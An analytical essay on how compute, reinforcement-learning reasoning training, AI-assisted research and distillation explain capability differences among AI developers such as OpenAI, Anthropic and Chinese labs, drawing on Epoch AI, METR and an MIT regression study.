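Epoch AI forecast when growth in RL compute would have to slow. RL compute had grown tenfold between o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart, while the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute started near R1's level and grew tenfold every three to five months, and the largest runs were at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would catch up with them after 8 to 15 months. RL compute could then grow only as fast as total training compute. Epoch AI expected that progress in reasoning might slow at that point, or earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems, but thought that better data and methods might keep progress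 fast.

The forecast about compute was almost certainly right. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every five months from R1's level in January 2025, it would have passed 10²⁸ FLOP by November 2026. That is about 30 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was still the largest known training run in September 2026. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that reportedly includes RL, and Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many took far less (机器之心).

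The slowdown in capability hasn't happened. The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose in a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, and the record has risen further since. A shortage of training problems doesn't seem to have stopped progress, at least at Anthropic, which runs thousands of RL environments (tasks with automatic grading).

Part of the explanation may be that pretraining began to improve again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Better RL methods could also have raised scores without more compute. The index can't separate these effects, because it measures only the finished models.

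### Equal loss, unequal ability

Models with nearly the same pretraining loss give the clearest evidence that pretraining isn't the whole story. The losses and AECI scores below come from charts that Kaplan published in December 2026, as 机器之心 reports them. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores as a check on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
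| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's. (Claude 3.6 is the informal name of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

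From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's score on the public index rose by 18 points in eleven months, while the loss barely changed. The best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year, so at that rate the same rise would have taken three years. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining but no reasoning stage. Its loss is clearly lower than o3's, but it scores about 10 points less on the public index. Even the 90% intervals of GPT-4.5 and o1 on that index don't overlap.

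The Claude models show that scores at equal loss can rise without reasoning training. Anthropic improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 3 AECI points in October 2024, before it had a reasoning model. The larger rise, of nearly 8 points, came with Claude 3.7 and extended thinking.

However, the table can't show how much of these gains came from RL compute. OpenAI increased RL compute between GPT-4o and o3, but it presumably also changed the training problems and methods, and it let the models think for much longer. Any of these changes could have raised the scores. The base models may differ too. Epoch AI thinks o3 could have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and two base models that predict OpenAI's code equally well might not be equally good at mathematics.

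Kaplan also chose these models to argue against using loss as a speed limit for AI development, so they are cases where loss is a poor guide to capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that pretraining loss usually sets a floor for a model's capability but no ceiling. A model with low loss is unlikely to be weak when finished, but one with higher loss can still overtake it through RL.

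The same pattern may hold over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's public score rose from 126 to 153 over those 33 months. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. This comparison is less reliable than the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, because OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected the losses for the change.

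DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the base model in this comparison is certain. R1 scores 139.7 on the public index and V3 scores 133.1. The gain of 6.6 points is only half as large as the one from GPT-4o to o1, but DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier reasoning model, so V3 had already learned some of what R1's training would teach. R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning, so RL doesn't account for the whole gain.

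### What reasoning training is worth in pretraining compute

Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute to OpenAI's GPT models, the same kind of curve it uses to estimate closed models' compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, divided by GPT-4o's compute.

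Reasoning training improved o1's score on GPQA Diamond about as much as a 9-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, Epoch AI's central estimate of this equivalent increase was about 10-fold, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than their base models. By the central estimate, this was much less compute than a larger pretraining run would have needed for the same gain, but the models used some of the savings at inference because they wrote longer answers.

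Epoch AI attributes roughly equal shares of the gain to extra training and extra thinking, based on runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The two gains multiply, so if the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3.2. This split probably overstates training's share, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote longer answers than its predecessor even without extended thinking.

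The estimate depends on some shaky assumptions. Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 was Claude 3.5 with only reasoning training added. Its curve also attributes all of the improvement between older GPT models to compute, although some must have come from better methods. This overstates the effect of compute, so the true gain from reasoning training could be higher. Epoch AI lacked the data to repeat the calculation for Qwen, DeepSeek, Grok or Gemini models.

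The gain also varies a lot from test to test. For Claude 3.7 with its largest thinking budget, it was four times as high on a mock version of AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning raised scores by more than 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, but made essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken.

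Epoch AI suspects that RL works best when a program can check the answers, as it can in mathematics. There are exceptions, such as AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers on which o1 beat GPT-4.5. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so an index made from them, such as the ECI, probably exaggerates how much RL improves a model in general. A developer that is ahead in RL will tend to have a larger lead on the ECI than in, say, creative writing.

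### Who scaled RL first

A gain of this size would give a temporary lead to whichever company got there first, even if its rivals had just as much compute. The best score on the public index did start to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI puts the change in April of that year, with growth 90% faster afterwards, and says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. (The first of them, o1-preview, came out in September.)

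The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist (2024) looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still active in late 2026. In 2024, only OpenAI's models began to improve faster. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, roughly twofold, in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and AI progress as a whole is not four times as fast as before, as it would be if it had sped up twice. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't also come from large-scale RL for reasoning, arriving a year or so after OpenAI's.

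Epoch AI's scores make it possible to follow the gap between the two companies. The table uses each one's best public model at the end of the month, leaving out OpenAI's Pro versions:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's lead, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | −1 |
| December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October), 134.3 | 8 |
| April 2025 | o3, 147.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 5 |
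| August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Claude Opus 4.1, 144.4 | 6 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, 153.3 | Claude Opus 4.5, 150.0 | 3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 158.7 | Claude Opus 4.7, 155.9 | 3 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 161.1 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | −1 |

The first half of the table supports nostalgebraist's argument. The companies were level in August 2024, and four months later OpenAI was 8 points ahead. OpenAI's pretraining loss didn't change between GPT-4o and o1, so the lead must have come from what it did after pretraining and from longer thinking.

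How Anthropic caught up is less clear. It released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Anthropic's score immediately jumped by 7.5 points. If RL also explains the later acceleration, Anthropic must have started with little RL and scaled it up only towards the end of the year. That is plausible, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it. Pretraining had also improved by the time Anthropic drew level. Fable 5 has a loss of 0.250, compared with 0.279 for the three Sonnet models.

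The choice of models also matters here. If the Pro versions are included, OpenAI's lead was still 5 points in December 2025 and nearly 6 in April 2026, and Anthropic then caught up almost entirely in one step, with Fable 5.

### AI assistance as the rival explanation

METR researchers, who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, explain the company's acceleration differently. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their findings. The researchers estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and are confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems helping with the research.

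This seriously challenges nostalgebraist, because METR had better evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic gave METR data on its RL and on training compute in each area, so METR should have been able to see a sudden increase in RL compute. METR also compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. That period already includes the jump to Claude 3.7, so the doubling is in addition to Anthropic's first gains from reasoning.

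Outsiders can't check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators also say that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Their estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included.

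The AI explanation also requires a very large effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If compute isn't growing any faster, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
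2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. New methods get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more help still. Cotra settles on a factor of about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the estimate. But people can easily overestimate how much faster a tool makes them, and the squaring in the second step makes the estimate sensitive to the assumption that work and compute matter equally. If the increase in RL came late, it wouldn't require such a large speed-up.

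Each explanation may be right about a different period. METR's researchers think that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, when nostalgebraist says the change happened. Those factors could include RL. Even if Anthropic's RL compute didn't grow unusually fast, better training problems and grading could have made that compute more productive.

A larger pretrained model could also account for some of the acceleration. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, and no other change of pace. The unreleased models in METR's data rule out a jump as the only change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), also on LessWrong, refits METR's chart and gets a good match with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If that is right, RL or AI assistance would explain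 less of the acceleration.

OpenAI's RL may have run ahead of its pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then, around March 2026, combined two years of research in one new model. If so, OpenAI led in 2025 because it started RL early, despite weak progress in pretraining, and its faster progress on pretraining loss in 2026 would partly be catching up. gw presents this as the simplest explanation to beat, not as a certainty.

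## Clusters, experiments and distillation

A developer's chips limit how much compute it could have used to train any of its models. The chips also do a lot of work that isn't counted in a model's training compute, such as testing new methods and generating text to train other models.

### What one site could do

Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation therefore performs:

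100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A month has about 2.6 million seconds, which brings the total to 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that to train, so a cluster of this size could have trained any one of those in a month.

The largest site is more than ten times as big. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment at xAI's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, could draw 946 megawatts in September 2026. If all of that equipment were Nvidia GB200 chips, the site would be equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, based on the conversion rates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It could then perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two and a half days. A three-month training run would use 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

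The limit is also rising. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

### What a whole company could do

Companies spread their work over several sites, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five leading developers had at the end of 2025. It counts in H100 equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's peak 8-bit speed counts as two. The last column follows by arithmetic, on the assumption that a company put every chip on one 16-bit run at 40% utilisation:

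| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.8 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.4 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.9 days |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4.7 days |

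Anthropic's chips could have done about 150 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A company with that much capacity could double or halve the training compute of its best model and barely change its total chip use. An outsider can therefore infer very little about the training compute of any one model from the company's total capacity.

These estimates vary in quality. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips from its reported spending nearly matches the number implied by this power. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Google's compute is even harder to estimate. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its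 cloud business, and some of the rest runs other services such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

For 2026, outsiders mostly have to judge compute from spending figures. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

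Spending is an imperfect measure of computation, though. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's. Yet if the memo is right, it ended the year with about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or that it may have paid less for Amazon's and Google's own chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. By contrast, Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic bought about half of its compute for the third quarter of 2026 under short-term commitments, which the company says cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

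### Where the compute goes

Some of the chips serve customers and the rest do research and development (R&D), which includes all training. Epoch AI has split the 2025 compute bills of three developers:

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
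| Z.ai, January–June | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Anthropic still gave R&D the larger share in 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year and estimated that less than a third of it served customers.

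Final training runs can account for only a small part of R&D spending. At $2 per chip hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s costs about $140 million. More than half of Anthropic's $8.9 billion went to R&D, which is enough for at least 30 such runs in six months. Anthropic released far fewer models than that, and most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Epoch AI similarly estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments.

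The experiments include small trials of new methods and larger runs to check that a method still works at scale. Some runs fail, and others produce models that the company never releases.

Companies also use models to prepare training material for other models. Epoch AI cites Kimi K2, for which Moonshot had models generate practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules. Models can also filter text for quality, or write out each step of the reasoning for a simple mathematics problem. The reward models that grade attempts in RL must be trained too, and a developer may have to generate millions of responses to do so. OpenAI's researchers gave their reward models and a "universal verifier" much of the credit for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

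Anthropic has published part of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of July 13–20, 2026, safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute and research led by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither share shows how much went to final training runs. That week could also have been unusual, for instance if a large run was under way.

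### What it costs to find a better method

A company with more chips can run more experiments, which could lead to better methods even if its final training runs are small. The size of this advantage depends on how much compute it takes to develop a new method.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

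Most of the totals are tiny by current standards. The experiments for the original Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. FlashAttention's experiments, which tested a faster way to compute attention, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount, in several cases because the new method gives exactly the same result as the old one and needs only a short test. A short test can still require a lot of hardware. The experiments for ZeRO, a technique for training a model across many chips, used machines with a combined peak speed of about 50 H100s.

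Barnett calculates that about half of the improvements would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. Among improvements that take a measurable amount of compute, the requirement is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be 10²⁴ FLOP, which OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed in 24 minutes.

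So every leading developer has enough chips to develop a method like these. But Barnett counts only published successes. A company that tries many ideas for each one that works, and then tests the good ones on larger models, needs far more compute than the papers report. The list also leaves out RL and anything that closed developers have kept secret, and their experiments may be much larger.

Published methods also spread to companies that did not help develop them. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 improvements that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and Barnett thinks that share is probably inflated because companies tend to cite their own research. The compute used to develop the other 12 came from other organisations' budgets.

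Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for how researchers and compute combine:

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. By this formula, OpenAI's methods would improve roughly 19% faster if both companies gave the same share of compute to R&D and had equally productive researchers. Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that pace, OpenAI's methods would be 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic's after one year and 1.9 times after three.

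That is a real advantage, but a rival could make it up with a few months of extra progress. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on Epoch AI's index during 2026, although it started the year with the smaller fleet.

Tadepalli wrote the post in reply to METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If AI made the researchers faster, Tadepalli argues, Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and the extra compute explains some of the acceleration. This reduces AI's share to less than half in Tadepalli's calculation. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, but the company's compute bills are at least consistent with it. They rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third, although growing sales and higher chip prices must account for some of the increase.

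### Large fleets with weaker models

Among the five developers in the table, capability rises roughly with the number of chips. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the most chips at the end of 2025, and in late 2026 they had the three best models on the public index. Some of this correlation probably arises because developers with good models earn more money to spend on chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of computing capacity.

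The match no longer holds once the comparison includes smaller companies. xAI owns the world's largest data centre, but its best model in August 2026, Grok 4.5, scored slightly below models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek on the index. DeepSeek's model, V4 Flash, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, about one two-hundredth of the estimate for xAI's older Grok 4.

The half-point difference between V4 Flash and Grok 4.5 isn't meaningful by itself, and nobody outside xAI knows how much compute Grok 4.5 took to train. Heavy tuning for benchmarks could also have inflated the Chinese models' scores. Even so, if chips determined capability, xAI should have had a clear lead over DeepSeek.

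By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Estimates of Grok's training compute based on the size of xAI's sites would now include chips that Claude runs on.

A company's fleet can grow while the compute it uses to train a new model falls. OpenAI's fleet grew more than fourfold during 2025, but Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, released in August, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released in February. GPT-5 nevertheless scores 12 points higher on the public index. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI gained more from extra RL on a smaller model than it would have from another very large pretraining run. OpenAI has not published a compute figure for either model.

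### How distillation works

Distillation lets one model benefit from the compute that went into another. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. A developer trains a large teacher model, or gets access to somebody else's.
2. The teacher processes a large amount of text or answers a large number of questions, and the developer records its output.
3. The developer trains a smaller student model to reproduce that output.

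In the original version, the student learns from the teacher's logits, the scores from which the teacher calculates a probability for every possible next token. In ordinary pretraining, the loss on each token depends only on the probability q that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

ordinary loss = −log q(actual token)

In distillation, the student has to match all of the teacher's probabilities p:

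distillation loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x), summed over every token x in the vocabulary

Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is". Ordinary training trains the student only to predict "Canberra". In distillation, a teacher might assign a probability of 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana", and the student learns from all of these numbers. It therefore gets more information from each token, and can become more capable than a model of the same size that had the same amount of ordinary training.

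A developer needs to run the teacher itself to get the full set of logits. Customers of a closed model generally receive only written answers, so they have to train the student on those. Epoch AI classes this method as synthetic data, but people commonly call both methods distillation. Written answers are especially useful for training reasoning models if they include the reasoning steps, because the student can then imitate the whole approach to a problem.

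Large companies routinely distil their own models. Meta, for example, trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth. A full account of a student's compute would include its own training, the teacher's training and the computation that produced the teacher's output. DistilBERT took 3% of its teacher's compute, so adding the teacher's training would make the total about 34 times as large.

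### Distillation against direct RL

DeepSeek tested distillation directly in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already pretrained, Qwen2.5-32B, and made two reasoning models from it. The first had more than 10,000 steps of RL. The second had no RL at all, and DeepSeek simply fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1. These are the percentages of problems that each model solved:

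| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B with direct RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen-32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher than the direct-RL model on every test, and on AIME it closed more than three quarters of the gap between that model and R1. Both small models started from the same pretrained model, so pretraining can't explain the result. The quality of the direct RL might explain part of it, since better training problems or a longer run could have improved that model. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from distillation than from RL on this scale, but that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more RL.

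The compute involved is very lopsided. DeepSeek didn't publish the length of the examples in tokens, but suppose that they averaged 10,000 tokens and that the student went through them twice:

| Part of the work | Calculation | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | V3's pretraining plus R1's estimated RL | 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Writing the examples | 2 × 37 billion active parameters × 8 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
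| Fine-tuning the student | 6 × 32 billion parameters × 16 billion tokens | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Under these assumptions, the student gained most of R1's reasoning ability with about a thousandth of the compute that went into R1. An outsider who counted only the student's pretraining and fine-tuning would conclude that its developer's methods were remarkably efficient.

The teacher and the student in this procedure can come from different companies. At $10 per million tokens, 8 billion tokens of output from a rival's model would cost $80,000. A company doing this would still have to pretrain a good base model and wait for the rival to release a model worth copying.

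### Chinese developers and the dispute over distillation

Distillation matters most for explaining how Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones with fewer chips. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, against 4.8-fold for the largest models elsewhere. By January 2025 the Chinese trend was about two years behind, which at 2.9-fold a year is a factor of about eight. (That data is old, and Epoch AI had to guess the compute of 11 important models from their benchmark scores.)

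Budgets differ even more. At annual rates, MiniMax spent about $190 million on R&D compute in 2025 and Z.ai about $370 million. Anthropic spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai. Chinese data centres are also smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

That would still be equal to about 80,000 H100s. If Huawei's chips reached 40% utilisation, the site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in five weeks. A shortage of chips would therefore not prevent a Chinese developer from doing a final training run as large as most of Anthropic's in 2026. Matching the thousands of experiments behind such a run would be much harder, and distillation is one way to get some of their benefit without repeating them.

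On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the United States in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

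The officials are right that distillation is standard. Microsoft and Nvidia have both used other companies' models as teachers. Nvidia used R1, so an American company has also distilled a Chinese model. But the fact that the technique is standard doesn't show whether the six companies broke the terms of service, or how much they gained.

According to Reuters, an unnamed US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

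The second view fits the public evidence better. DeepSeek's experiment shows that distillation can greatly improve a small model that already has good pretraining, but the teacher in that experiment, R1, was DeepSeek's own model. Chinese developers also had cheaper ways to make progress, including published methods and very sparse mixtures of experts.

On the other hand, distillation could easily matter more than the public evidence suggests, because a company that broke a rival's terms would have little reason to report it. The lag of several months between American and Chinese models doesn't help decide this, since it could result either from waiting to distil each new American model or from working independently with fewer chips. A better test would repeat DeepSeek's comparison at full scale, by training the same Chinese base model with and without text from American models.

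## How much of the gap compute explains in statistical studies

Comparing a few models can show that compute isn't the only factor in capability, but not how much it matters across the industry. To measure that, researchers fit a regression to many models at once. The regression estimates how much scores rise with compute and attributes the remaining differences in scores to release date, developer or the individual model.

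The claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT published in February 2026. The study is good evidence that compute matters a great deal, but much weaker evidence about the gap between any two leading developers, and it excludes reasoning models.

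### The MIT regression

Mertens and colleagues collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly open-weight models from the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Each had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, which they corrected for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute with the 6ND rule and fitted this equation:

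ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here p is the score, and the left side is its log-odds, which rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The models are grouped into three periods, and all models from the same period have the same period effect, which represents methods shared across the field. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" in the title. The remainder is what is specific to each model.

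The fitted slope β is 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. That would take a model from 50% to 69%.

To express the other effects as compute, Mertens and colleagues look for the factor M that would raise the score by the same amount. Since multiplying compute by M adds β × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds:

M = 10^(effect / β)

The effect of the last period relative to the first is 0.692, which gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or 7.5. A developer at the start of the sample would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as a developer at the end to get the same score.

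Mertens and colleagues then used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among the factors. This method adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, developer effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45%. When they split those 122 models into two halves by compute, developer effects explain as much as 34% of the variation within a half.

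The large unexplained share is to be expected. On the leaderboard, 770 models derive from only 211 base models, and each derived model takes its token count from its base. Many models therefore have almost the same compute figure but different scores.

The percentages also depend on which models are in the sample. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, so compute could explain a large share of the differences in capability. If all the models had used the same amount, compute would explain none of the differences, however strongly it affects capability. The 32% and 45% are averages over this very wide range, and the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic probably differ in compute by far less than a factor of 1,321.

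### What the developer effects are worth

These are the developer effects from the full sample, measured against small developers. The last column applies the conversion formula:

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
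| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | about 60 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | about 60 |

Microsoft and Nvidia are estimated to be about six times as efficient as OpenAI, and DeepSeek ranks last. Few people would rank the developers' methods in this order. One likely reason for the result is that the effect includes the benefit of distillation. Mertens and colleagues also find weak evidence that developers of smaller models get higher efficiency factors.

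The estimated differences in compute efficiency also change a great deal with the sample. OpenAI's advantage over Meta is 0.270 in log-odds in the full sample, equivalent to 2.2 times the compute. Among the large models of major developers, the advantage is 0.698, equivalent to 31 times the compute. Much of the increase comes from the lower slope used to convert log-odds to compute, which is only 0.467 for large models. At the full-sample slope, an advantage of 0.698 would be equivalent to less than 8 times the compute.

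The estimated effects for OpenAI and Anthropic differ by only 0.065 in log-odds, a factor of 1.2, while one standard error on either effect is about a factor of 7. The ratio between the two could still be known more precisely than either effect alone. The standard errors are largest for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which train very big models, and tiny for Microsoft and Nvidia, which suggests that they mostly reflect uncertainty about the slope. An error in the slope would shift OpenAI and Anthropic in the same direction.

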